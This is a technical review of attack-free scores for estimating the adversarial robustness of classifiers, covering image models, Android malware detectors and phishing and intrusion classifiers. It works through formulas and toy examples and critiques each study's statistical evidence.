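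The method still needs one gradient per class, so each image takes 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, compared with 20 for a 20-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, computing the score took 3.2 times as long as 20-step PGD for a ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for a vision transformer.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a black-box version for auditors without access to gradients. It moves the input a tiny step forwards and backwards along random directions and records how the log-probabilities change. Its scores were far lower than the white-box scores, at 0.0056 against 5.95 on a set of medical images and 0.0032 against 0.73 on CIFAR-100. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the worst one, so the black-box version probably reflects average sensitivity more than worst-case sensitivity. Both versions gave the medical images the higher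 score, but the comparison covered only these two datasets.

#### Agreement with attacks

Zhang and colleagues summarise the score over a set of inputs in two ways. One is the average of ‖F(x)‖₂, where a higher value means a more fragile model. The other is the average of 1/‖F(x)‖₂, where a higher value means a more robust one. They compared both with the success rates of PGD and of CW, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, on four CIFAR-10 models that they had trained adversarially with CW:

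| Model | Average of ‖F‖₂ | Average of 1/‖F‖₂ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The average of 1/‖F‖₂ ranks the four models in the same order as the CW attack, and its rank correlation with PGD is 0.8. For the average of ‖F‖₂, the rank correlations are 0.8 with CW and 0.4 with PGD. With only four models, the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 24, and comparing two versions of the score with two attacks gives four chances of a match. The printed success rates fit fractions such as 42/77 and 73/77, which suggests that the attacks covered about 100 images per model, although Zhang and colleagues describe samples of 500.

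They set the PGD results aside because the models had been trained against a different attack, which is a weak reason when estimating vulnerability. PGD succeeded more often than CW on all four models, so it gives the tighter lower bound on their vulnerability. Both attacks ran for only 20 steps. The score also assumes an ℓ2 attacker, while the PGD attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The average of 1/‖F‖₂ agrees better with the attacks than the average of ‖F‖₂, but it is less stable. It depends heavily on the few inputs for which ‖F‖₂ is almost zero, which is presumably why VGG16's average is nearly 100,000. Two comparisons include what appears to be the same ResNet18, but its average 1/‖F‖₂ is 124.6 in one and 186.5 in the other, while its average ‖F‖₂ changes only from 0.77 to 0.82.

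Results on other data are mixed. On the medical images, both versions rank the vision transformer as more robust than ResNet18, which matches the CW results. They give the same ranking on CIFAR-100, but there CW succeeds slightly more often against the transformer (65.2%) than against ResNet18 (62.1%). When Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet18 across datasets, the average of ‖F‖₂ was 5.95 for the medical images and 1.11 for ImageNet. This suggests that the medical model is more fragile, but CW succeeded on only 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones. The average of 1/‖F‖₂ ranked the two models correctly.

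They also ranked architectures using upper bounds on the Jacobian, without measuring any trained model. From least to most robust, the ranking was DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, VGG16 was the most robust of the four under both attacks and by both versions of the score. A trained network's Jacobian can be much smaller than its upper bound, and the gap differs from one network to another.

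Zhang and colleagues write that the score can "to some extent" replace CW and CLEVER, another attack-free score based on gradients. Elsewhere they say it is not intended to replace attack-based measures such as AutoAttack accuracy, and they recommend it for diagnosing why a model is vulnerable. They leave tests on the models of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, to future work.

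## Scores from explanations alone: Android malware and black-box image classifiers

We can also estimate vulnerability without an attack by measuring how evenly the attributions for a prediction are spread over the features, or how large they are in total. Researchers have tried evenness on Android malware detectors and total size on image classifiers. The results seem to conflict, because robustness was associated with even explanations in malware detection but with sharp ones in image recognition.

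### Evading a detector that relies on few features

Suppose a linear detector flags an app as malware when its score is zero or more. An app has three features whose attributions add up to 1, and the detector's constant term is −0.4, so the app's score is 0.6. If the attributions are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), an attacker who cancels the first feature lowers the score to −0.3 and evades detection. If they are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), cancelling one feature leaves a score of 0.27, so the attacker has to cancel a second one.

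This matters for malware because attackers usually want to change an app as little as possible. They can add a permission that the app never uses or code that never runs, but every addition takes work and may have side effects. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) asked whether the evenness of an explanation can indicate how many such changes a detector will withstand.

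They measure evenness in two ways. Both start from the absolute attributions of m features. Let F(k) be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. The first measure is

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · [ m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m)) ]

and the second compares the average attribution with the largest one:

E₂ = (Σ|aᵢ|) / (m · max|aᵢ|)

For the two explanations in the example, they give:

| Attributions | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | E₁ | E₂ |
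|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | (2/2) · (3 − 2.85) = 0.15 | 1 / (3 · 0.9) = 0.37 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 | (2/2) · (3 − 2) = 1 | 1 / (3 · ⅓) = 1 |

When an attacker can cancel features, F(k) is also the share of the total attribution that k changes remove. E₁ is low when the first few changes remove most of the total. E₂ depends only on the largest attribution, so a single dominant feature affects it strongly.

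Multiplying all the attributions by ten changes neither measure, so they avoid the scale problem of raw gradient norms. But because they ignore size, an app that the detector barely flags and one that it flags by a huge margin can have equally even explanations.

### The Android experiments

Melis and colleagues used two collections of apps, DREBIN and Tesseract. The DREBIN apps date from 2010 to 2012. Tesseract has about 117,000 legitimate and 12,700 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Its malware is harder to recognise, with most samples flagged by only 4 to 10 antivirus scanners, compared with 30 to 35 for most of the DREBIN malware. The full set has more than a million yes-or-no features.

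The researchers trained five detectors on 60,000 apps in each of five random splits. Three were ordinary linear models: a support vector machine (SVM), a logistic regression and a ridge classifier. The fourth was an SVM with a curved boundary. The fifth, Sec-SVM, is a linear SVM that caps the size of every weight, typically at 0.25, so that no single feature can dominate. With that cap, lowering a score from 5 to zero takes at least 20 added features.

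The attacks were white-box and could again only add features. They used a form of PGD adapted to yes-or-no features to search for the additions that most lowered the scores of 1,000 malicious apps. Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the others before the attack, but an attacker needed more than 20 additions on average to evade it.

To summarise an app's robustness in one number, Melis and colleagues average e^(−loss) over attacks of increasing size. The result is 1 if the attacks cause no loss and approaches 0 as the losses grow. With the logistic loss, e^(−loss) is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer. If the losses at three attack sizes are 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, the app's robustness is the average of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, which is 0.5. Unlike an attack success rate, this score also counts changes in confidence that don't alter the verdict.

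They then correlated robustness with evenness across apps, separately for each detector. These are the rank correlations for E₁:

| Detector | Integrated Gradients, DREBIN | Integrated Gradients, Tesseract | Plain gradient, DREBIN | Plain gradient, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Logistic | 0.66 | 0.36 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ridge | 0.47 | 0.26 | Undefined | Undefined |
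| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Curved SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.41 | −0.64 |

Melis and colleagues conclude that evenness is strongly connected with robustness when the explanation comes from Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients, and that the plain gradient is unreliable. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so for the four linear detectors, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives exactly the same attributions as Gradient×Input. The agreement between the two methods is therefore independent evidence only for the nonlinear SVM.

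A linear detector has the same plain gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness can't be used to rank apps. Only the nonlinear SVM provides a real test, and for that model the correlation changed sign between the two collections, which is a good reason not to use the plain gradient.

The correlations are much weaker on the newer apps. The paper's text reports p-values below 0.01 for all the detectors on Tesseract, but its results table lists some of them only as below 0.1. The sample seems to be about 100 apps, since that size fits the reported p-value of 0.709 for a Pearson correlation of 0.04. With that many apps, the ridge classifier's rank correlation of 0.08 with E₂ is indistinguishable from zero, and even the 0.26 in the table has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.43.

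Comparing detectors with each other is closer to what a developer needs. Melis and colleagues compared each detector's average evenness with its average detection rate, at a 1% false-alarm rate, under attacks that add between 1 and 50 features. The two again rose together for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, mostly with p-values below 0.01, and the plain gradient again did poorly. But there were only five detectors, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was designed with capped weights to make it both even and robust, so we would expect it to fit the pattern.

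Computing an evenness score with Gradient×Input takes one gradient per app, whereas an attack can take thousands of steps. Melis and colleagues recommend the score for choosing the most resilient of several detectors, but limit the claim to sparse attacks on yes-or-no features. They say someone would have to devise a similar measure for continuous features.

### Evenness, app size and margin

A feature that an app doesn't have gets an attribution of zero, as the black pixel does under an all-black baseline. The explanation of the original app, on which the score is based, therefore leaves out every feature that an attacker who can only add features will use.

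In a linear detector, the best features to add are the ones with the most negative weights, and they are nearly the same for every app. A given number of additions therefore lowers all scores by about the same amount, so an app's robustness depends mainly on its starting score, or margin. If the evenness of an app's explanation correlates with robustness across apps, it is probably because evenness correlates with the margin, which can be read off the detector without computing an explanation. Melis and colleagues don't test whether evenness helps predict robustness once the margin is known.

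The number of features in an app may explain part of the link. The study sets m to 1,000 when it computes evenness, although most of a typical app's attributions are zero. If s features have equal attributions and the rest are zero, E₁ is (s − 1)/999. E₁ can therefore be at most 4.2% for an app with 43 features and 20.3% for one with 204. So E₁ partly reflects the number of features, and an app with many suspicious features is also likely to have a high score.

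Two apps that the study describes in detail show how much the choice of m matters. The first belongs to the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the second to the Plankton family:

| App and detector | E₁ | E₂ | Additions needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM | 73.0% | 66.2% | 31 |
| Plankton, curved SVM | 60.7% | 25.8% | 31 |
| Plankton, Sec-SVM | 63.1% | 52.7% | 39 |

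On the Plankton app, the more even detector needs more additions, as expected. But Sec-SVM's attributions are more even on FakeInstaller than on Plankton, even though FakeInstaller is easier to disguise. The printed percentages imply that these evenness values use m = 43 for FakeInstaller and m = 204 for Plankton, presumably the numbers of features in the two apps. With m = 1,000 for both, E₂ would be about 2.8% for FakeInstaller and 10.8% for Plankton, which would match the order of difficulty in the attack. The score isn't yet well defined, because changing the number of zero attributions can reverse its ranking.

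It's also unclear whether the experiment was free of attacks. One passage describes computing the attributions on malware from the test set, but the diagram of the procedure shows them computed on the attacked versions of the apps. If the diagram is right, the explanations would include the features added by the attack, and the score would rely on information that an evaluator can get only by attacking.

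### Summing LIME weights

*Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (Vora and Samala, 2022) proposes a score for auditors who have a model's outputs but no gradients or labels. Vora and Samala reason that a robust model should have a small input gradient, and that LIME weights can stand in for the gradient when it is unavailable. They run LIME on n unlabelled inputs, with 1,000 variants of each, sum the absolute weights for each input, and divide the average sum by the number of features, d.

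The result is the "brittle-score":

(1/nd) · Σ ‖LIME weights for xᵢ‖₁

A higher score should mean lower robust accuracy. Vora and Samala say that the score is meaningful only for comparing models on the same dataset.

In a first test, they trained three small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, once in the ordinary way and once with PGD. The adversarially trained version had the lower score for all three architectures. They then scored 15 ready-made models, taking the robust accuracies from RobustBench:

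| Dataset | Images scored | Robust accuracy, lowest to highest | Brittle-score in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0, 41.4, 49.3, 56.2, 60.3, 66.6 | 0.6028, 0.5984, 0.5962, 0.5960, 0.5960, 0.5956 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 4.0, 19.0, 28.5, 30.0, 36.9 | 0.6073, 0.6012, 0.5992, 0.5984, 0.5977 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0, 26.2, 29.2, 38.1 | 0.74341, 0.74314, 0.74312, 0.74309 |

The score orders the models in every dataset correctly, apart from one tie. The three undefended models are easy cases, so a fairer test uses only the 12 defended ones. A random score would have about a 1 in 8,600 chance of ordering those correctly within all three datasets. That is better evidence than you might expect from such a small sample, provided the selection was neutral. RobustBench lists many more models, and Vora and Samala don't explain how they chose these.

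The models' scores differ very little. On ImageNet, the best model's score is 0.04% below the undefended model's, and the three defended models lie within 0.00005 of each other. These scores are averages over 100 images, given without error bars. If the scores of individual images varied by only 1%, the standard error of the average would be about 0.0007, more than twice the gap between the undefended model and the best one. Using the same images for every model would cancel some of this variation, but LIME also draws its variants at random. Repeating the calculation with new variants and new images would show whether the ImageNet order is stable.

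The small size of the effect also casts doubt on the explanation for it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found gradient norms about 50 to 100 times smaller in adversarially trained ImageNet models than in ordinary models of the same architecture. If LIME weights approximated the gradient, the brittle-score should fall by a similar factor, but it falls by only a fraction of a percent. Nearly all of the score must therefore come from something robust and fragile models share.

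The way the weights are fitted may be one cause. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and 1,000 variants aren't enough to determine that many weights. The software therefore has to group pixels or add a penalty that favours small weights, and the total depends on those settings. Vora and Samala refer readers to the original LIME paper for ways of sampling variants. An auditor who used other settings might get different scores and possibly a different ranking.

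The score also requires many queries. The CIFAR evaluations used 3 million per model and the ImageNet one used 100,000. That is 1,000 forward passes per image, far more computation than 20-step PGD. An auditor with access to gradients would do better to run the attack. Without gradient access, the score has the advantage of needing no labels, but it assumes numerical outputs whose scale is comparable between models.

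### Sharper explanations in robust image classifiers

Vora and Samala also say that robust models have sharper explanations, based on looking at explanations of MNIST digits. But their score measures total size, not sharpness, so it doesn't directly contradict the malware score. The evidence for an opposite sign comes from other work on image classifiers.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain the effect in a linear model. When an ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the loss under attack is

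g( ε · Σ|wᵢ| − y · Σ wᵢxᵢ )

where y is +1 or −1 and g is an increasing function such as the logistic loss. Each unit of weight on a feature costs ε and earns, on average, the strength of the link between that feature and the label. Suppose ε is 0.1. A feature with a strength of 0.5 earns 0.4 per unit of weight after the attack, while one with a strength of 0.05 loses 0.05. Ordinary training would use both. Adversarial training tends to push the weight of the weak feature towards zero, and the attributions become concentrated on the strong one.

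Chalasani and colleagues observed the same concentration in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, using both Integrated Gradients and a fast approximation of SHAP. In logistic models, an L1 penalty on the weights concentrated the attributions almost as well. It concentrated them much less in the convolutional networks, so sparse attributions in deep networks don't simply reflect sparse weights.

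Studies of images often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the malware study's first measure turned upside down:

Gini = (1 − 1/m) · (1 − E₁)

For images with thousands of pixels, the Gini coefficient is almost exactly 1 − E₁, so the two fields' results can be compared directly. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, measured the Gini coefficient of a ResNet18's gradients. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised it from 0.544 to 0.933. In the malware study's terms, evenness fell from about 0.46 to 0.07, while accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 33.3%. On CIFAR-100, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.530 to 0.666 and accuracy under attack from 0% to 24.6%. Ranking the models by evenness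 would have placed the less robust one first on both datasets.

The malware result appears to have had no direct replication or refutation in 2025 or 2026, and the recent work concerns images. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the explanation from linear models to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They study a close relative of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how far an attack can move the output. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at suitable rates, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, favouring those with low complexity and a small average gradient, measured in the dual norm of the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, and penalising it tends to drive small gradient entries to zero.

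ℓ2 attacks lead to a penalty on the ℓ2 norm, which creates no such preference for zeros. Lunk and colleagues tested this in deeper networks, which their proof doesn't cover. ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks had sparser gradients and smaller ℓ1 norms than ordinarily trained ones, and larger training budgets made the gradients sparser still. Public ResNet50 models for ImageNet showed the same trend. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not increase sparsity. A sharp explanation may therefore show which attack a developer trained against, and a model hardened against ℓ2 attacks could look no different from an undefended one.

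*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) builds sparsity into the classifier's inputs. It compares two ways of compressing inputs before classification. Ordinary principal component analysis mixes all the features into each summary number, while a sparse version uses only a few. The classifiers with sparse inputs withstood both white-box and black-box attacks better. For linear classifiers, the paper derives guarantees against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and traces the gain to smaller dual norms, which means that sparsity helped by reducing the total effect of many small changes. These results don't cover an attacker who changes a few features a great deal.

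### Few large changes or many small ones

A toy case shows how the attacker's options can reverse a ranking. Take two linear detectors that both give an input a margin of 0.6:

| | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Evenness E₁ | 0.15 | 1 |
| Total slope | 1 | 1.5 |
| Margin after changing one feature by 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Margin after changing all three by 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

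Evenness gives the right ranking for the attack on one feature, which Q survives, and total slope gives the right ranking for the attack on all three, which P survives.

More generally, let T be the sum of the absolute slopes of the margin and F(k) the share that belongs to the k steepest features. An attacker who may change k features by up to ε each can lower the margin M by about ε · T · F(k). The smallest ε that changes the prediction is then roughly

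M / (T · F(k))

If the attacker can change every feature, F(k) is 1 and evenness has no effect, which leaves the distance estimate for an ℓ∞ attack. If k is small, F(k) can be anywhere from k/n to 1, where n is the number of features, and evenness can matter as much as the total. Evenness scores omit M and T, while the LIME score is meant to estimate something like T and omits M and F(k).

By this account, evenness should never be harmful in itself. For a fixed total, evenness protects against sparse attacks and doesn't affect dense ones. Robust image classifiers have uneven gradients because the training that reduces T also removes weak features.

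Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They added a term to adversarial training that rewards the model for pointing its gradient in the same direction as an ordinary model's gradient. The term ignores the gradient's length, so it can spread the gradient over more pixels without making it larger. They then covered the most important regions of each image with white patches. On ImageNet-100 they obtained:

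| Training | Gini coefficient | Total slope, relative to ordinary | Accuracy under dense attack | Error with white patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.544 | 100% | 0% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.933 | 1.9% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial, with gradient alignment | 0.694 | 2.0% | 31.2% | 24.2% |

Alignment made the gradient far more even and left its total almost unchanged. It lowered accuracy under dense attack by only 2 points and cut the error with white patches by nearly 17. When the researchers added noise to the most important pixels instead, alignment cut the error from around 70% to around 10%. Both results fit the formula.

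Noise and patches are not optimised attacks, so these figures are weaker evidence about a determined adversary than the malware results are. They fit a pattern that Duan, Chen and colleagues reported earlier in *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*. A few features dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models, more so as the training budget grows, and disturbing those features with noise or patches easily breaks the models.

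The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images. The adversarially trained network also has the more concentrated gradient on this dataset, but its error under black patches is lower, at 40.5% compared with 56.2% for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues suspect that evenness matters less when there are fewer pixels, and the difference in Gini coefficient was also smaller on CIFAR-100. Such exceptions are consistent with the formula, because a large enough reduction in T can outweigh an increase in F(k).

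The margin can also outweigh both, because a large disturbance doesn't change the prediction if the margin is larger. On ImageNet-100, the squared slopes of the patched pixels add up to 166 in the ordinary network and 1.1 in the adversarially trained one, yet the ordinary network makes fewer errors. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its higher confidence, which averages 97% on correctly classified images, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained network.

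The threat model therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent conflict between the malware and image results. The malware correlations mostly compare apps within one detector, and the margin may explain them, while the image results compare models that differ in both total slope and evenness.

In the ImageNet-100 table, the ordinary network makes the fewest errors when patches cover important regions but fails completely when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. No single ranking of the three networks is right for both cases, so better measurement won't produce a universal score. A score could instead take k, the number of features changed, as an input and give M / (T · F(k)) for a range of values, from one feature to all of them. This needs only the gradient of the margin but, like every first-order estimate, is less reliable when the gradient changes as the input is perturbed.

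## Combining attribution and gradient feature by feature: phishing and intrusion detection

Unlike the formula M / (T · F(k)), the product score Σ |aᵢ| · |gᵢ| uses attributions as well as gradients.

Scoring each feature by the product of its attribution and gradient size is attractive for phishing and intrusion detection, where every feature has a name and an analyst wants to know which ones to protect. However, there appears to be no published study that compares such a score with attack success rates. The evidence comes from worked examples and from studies that measure attribution and gradient size separately or combine attributions with something else.

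### The case for multiplying

Attributions and gradients can each mislead on their own. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three parts, each depending on one feature. The baseline is zero, and an attacker can change any feature by up to 0.1:

| Feature's part of the output | Value | Attribution | Slope | Product | Largest effect of the attacker's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 1 per unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
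| Rises to 1, then stays flat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ripple, 0.01 · sin(1000x) | Any | At most 0.01 | Up to 10 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.02 |

Attribution alone gives the flat feature the same score as the steady one, and the gradient alone can score the ripple ten times as high as the steady feature. Multiplying the two correctly ranks the steady feature first. If a network's output has many small ripples, it makes sense to check a steep local slope against an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients, which also uses gradients farther from the input.

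Research on training also offers some indirect support. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) describes a training penalty that discourages changes in attributions, weighting each feature's change by its original attribution. When the researchers removed only the weighting, accuracy fell substantially on both clean and attacked images, as did two measures of explanation robustness. So concentrating on the features a model relies on can help. But the penalty multiplies an attribution by a change in attribution, not by an input gradient. A quantity that works well as a training penalty may also still rank finished models badly, as the gradient norm did.

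### A linear classifier with two features

A linear model is the easiest case for a product score, because its gradient is the same everywhere and the common attribution methods agree. One example is a classifier with weights (2, 1) and a bias of 0 that predicts the positive class when its output is above zero. The average input is (0, 0), and the input to be scored is (0, 1), which gives an output of 1.

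| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 1 |
| Change that flips the decision on its own | 0.5 | 1 |

The product score assigns all the risk to the second feature, although the first needs only half as large a change. The first feature has its average value, so it contributed nothing to this prediction, but an attacker can still change it. This problem will occur often in tabular data, where many features of a typical record are close to average.

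The total product score is no better than the ranking. If the attacker may change both features by up to ε, the output can fall by 3ε, and the decision flips at ε = 1/3. Raising the bias to 2 raises the output to 3, so the attacker needs ε = 1, three times as much. The attributions and gradients don't change, so the product score is still 1.

The score can rank different inputs in reverse order of risk. With the bias back at 0, the input (0, 2) has an output of 2 and takes a budget of 2/3 to flip, twice as much as (0, 1). Its product score is also twice as large, which is supposed to mean twice the risk. This happens because an input far from the average tends to have large attributions and may also have a large margin. In a real dataset, a product score could therefore tend to be higher for inputs that are harder to flip.

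The score also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by 10 makes the raw gradient norm 10 times larger and the product score 100 times larger.

With Gradient×Input, the attribution already contains the gradient, so the product counts it twice:

|aᵢ| · |gᵢ| = |xᵢ| · gᵢ²

Suppose two features have slopes of 1 and 2 and values of 5 and 1. An attacker who can set one feature to zero lowers the score by 5 with the first or by 2 with the second, while an attacker limited to small changes can move the score twice as far with the second. Multiplying each feature's attribution by its slope gives 5 and 4, which slightly favours the first. This ranks the features in the wrong order for small changes and greatly understates the difference between them for deletions.

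An obvious fix is to divide the attributions by their total, which turns the score into a weighted average slope, and then divide the margin by that average. This removes the scale problem and makes the result depend on the bias. For the original input, the repaired score gives a distance of 1 when the bias is 0 and 3 when the bias is 2. The true budgets are 1/3 and 1, so the ratio is correct but both distances are three times too large.

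Weighting by attribution never lowers the estimated distance below the plain margin-over-gradient estimate. This is because a weighted average of slopes can't exceed the steepest slope, and the dual norm of the gradient is at least as large as the steepest slope, whichever ℓp budget the attacker has. In a linear model, where the plain estimate is exact, any error from the weighting makes an input look safer than it is.

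### Dividing by the gradient

Etmann and colleagues (2019) use the two quantities in another way. They add up Gradient×Input over all the features and divide the total by the length of the gradient:

|Σ xᵢgᵢ| / ‖g‖

This measures how closely the gradient lines up with the input. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) reports and builds on Etmann and colleagues' finding that the gradient and input correlate more strongly as a model becomes more robust.

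The ratio does much better on the two-feature classifier. Its numerator is 1, and for an attacker who can change both features, the matching norm of the gradient is 3. The ratio is therefore 1/3, exactly the budget the attacker needs. Rescaling the output doesn't change the ratio. For the input (0, 2), the ratio is 2/3, which is also correct.

But when the bias rises to 2, the true budget rises to 1 while the ratio stays at 1/3, because a bias adds to the output without appearing in Gradient×Input. ReLU networks have the same problem. On each linear piece, the output is Σ xᵢgᵢ plus a constant, and the constant is zero everywhere only if the network has no biases.

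The ratio also depends on where a feature's zero point is set. Suppose we shift the first feature's scale so that its value is 1 instead of 0, and change the bias to −2 to compensate. The classifier makes the same decisions and is just as easy to attack, but Σ xᵢgᵢ is now 3 and the ratio is 1. Coding pixels from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 could change a model's ratio in the same way.

A complete attribution method could fix both problems, because the base value plus the attributions equals the model's output. For the classifier with a bias of 2, the sum is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and dividing by the gradient's norm of 3 gives the correct budget of 1. But the numerator is then just the output, which we can get from the model without computing attributions. If the attributions explain the margin, as they should when there are several classes, the result is the margin-over-gradient estimate again.

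Attributions divide up a known total, so they don't improve on the margin and the gradient as a measure of how large the risk is. They may help locate the risk, but the two-feature example shows that this isn't guaranteed, because attributions identify the features that produced the current output and an attacker may prefer to change others.

### Gradients and SHAP drift in two security classifiers

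*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, February 2026) is the published work that comes closest to testing feature attributions and gradient size on security data. Rajhans and Khawarey trained small neural networks with two hidden layers on two datasets. One has about 11,000 web addresses, each with 30 features and labelled as phishing or legitimate. The other, UNSW-NB15, has about 175,000 records of network traffic, each with 42 features and labelled as normal or malicious. They standardised all features, so a change of 1 means one standard deviation.

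For each feature, they averaged the absolute gradient of the loss over 256 test inputs. They also measured SHAP drift, the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value when the input is attacked:

Δφᵢ = average of |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value and x′ is the attacked version of x. Drift depends on x′, so an evaluator has to run an attack to compute drift or any score that includes it.

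Rajhans and Khawarey report that the features with the largest gradients are mostly the ones with the most drift, and conclude that the same features dominate both the model's confidence and its vulnerability. However, they give no correlation coefficient, and the examples they name don't overlap. On the phishing data, they name features concerning insecure forms, dashes in the address and mismatched domain names for large gradients, and features concerning redirecting links and resources loaded from other sites for drift. The full charts may agree better than these examples, but a rank correlation over all 30 features would be needed to show that.

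Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence that SHAP adds anything to the gradient. In a linear model, FGSM moves every feature by ε, so a feature with weight wᵢ has a drift of ε|wᵢ|. Its average loss gradient is |wᵢ| times the same constant for every feature, so the two rankings are identical whatever the data. In a network that is close to linear over the range of the attack, drift is still roughly proportional to the gradient.

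Showing that a feature is vulnerable would require attacking that feature alone and counting the errors, but the attacks in this study changed all the features together. The networks, gradients, clean SHAP values and attack results would otherwise have been enough to test a product score. For each input, a researcher could compare the score with the smallest budget at which a strong attack succeeds, and check whether the score predicts that budget better than the margin alone does. Rajhans and Khawarey have published the code for a later study with the same kind of networks, so this test would not take much work.

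### The robustness index

To summarise how the networks fared under attack, Rajhans and Khawarey define a robustness index, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫₀^ε_max accuracy(ε) dε

The index is 0.6 both for a model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.3 and for one whose accuracy stays at 0.6, so it doesn't show the budget at which a model fails. The study used ten budgets between 0 and 0.3.

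The index mixes vulnerability with ordinary mistakes, as robust accuracy does. Dividing it by the clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the attack success rate, averaged over the budgets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | RI, FGSM | Implied average success, FGSM | RI, PGD | Implied average success, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.91 | 0.615 | 32% | 0.756 | 17% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.74 | 0.692 | 6% | 0.733 | 1% |

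Under PGD, the phishing network has a higher index than the traffic network, but the attack turns a far larger share of its correct answers into wrong ones. The traffic network looks similar mainly because it makes so many mistakes before any attack.

Rajhans and Khawarey also claim a clear inverse relationship between the number of features and robustness, but their results don't support it. Compared with the network with 30 features, the one with 42 has a higher index under FGSM and a lower index under PGD. Two datasets from different fields couldn't establish such a relationship anyway.

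The figures for adversarial training have a more serious problem. After the traffic network was retrained with some FGSM examples in each batch, its clean accuracy was 0.73, but its printed indices were 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. The index is an average of accuracies that start at the clean value and decline, so it can't exceed 0.73. The paper's summary also says the index improved by up to 9%, while its results table shows gains of 0.10 to 0.19. Adversarial training probably helped, since the later study reports gains of roughly 0.08 to 0.12, but we can't tell how much from the February figures.

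An appendix tries to connect the index with gradients by assuming that accuracy declines at a rate proportional to the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, so that smaller gradients mean a higher index. The example of the rescaled logits shows that this does not hold in general. The initial decline depends on how many correctly classified inputs lie close to the boundary, and estimating that requires both the margin and the gradient.

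### Why PGD looked weaker than FGSM

PGD did less damage than FGSM in both networks. At the largest budget, FGSM reduced the phishing network's accuracy to 0.30 and PGD only to about 0.72. This result is suspicious because FGSM is PGD with one full-sized step, and more steps should help the attacker. In the February paper, Rajhans and Khawarey suggested that the projection back into the budget makes PGD more conservative on standardised data.

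The attack settings suggest a simpler cause. PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM could move every feature by the full budget, which was as high as 0.30. Six of the ten budgets were larger than 0.10, so PGD could not use them fully.

The reported numbers fit this explanation closely. If PGD's effect stops growing at a budget of 0.10, accuracy should fall from 0.91 to 0.72 over the first third of the range and then stay level. With a straight-line fall, the average accuracy would be 0.752, and the reported index is 0.756. For FGSM, a straight line from 0.91 to 0.30 passes through about 0.71 at a budget of 0.10, almost the same accuracy that PGD reached at a budget of 0.30.

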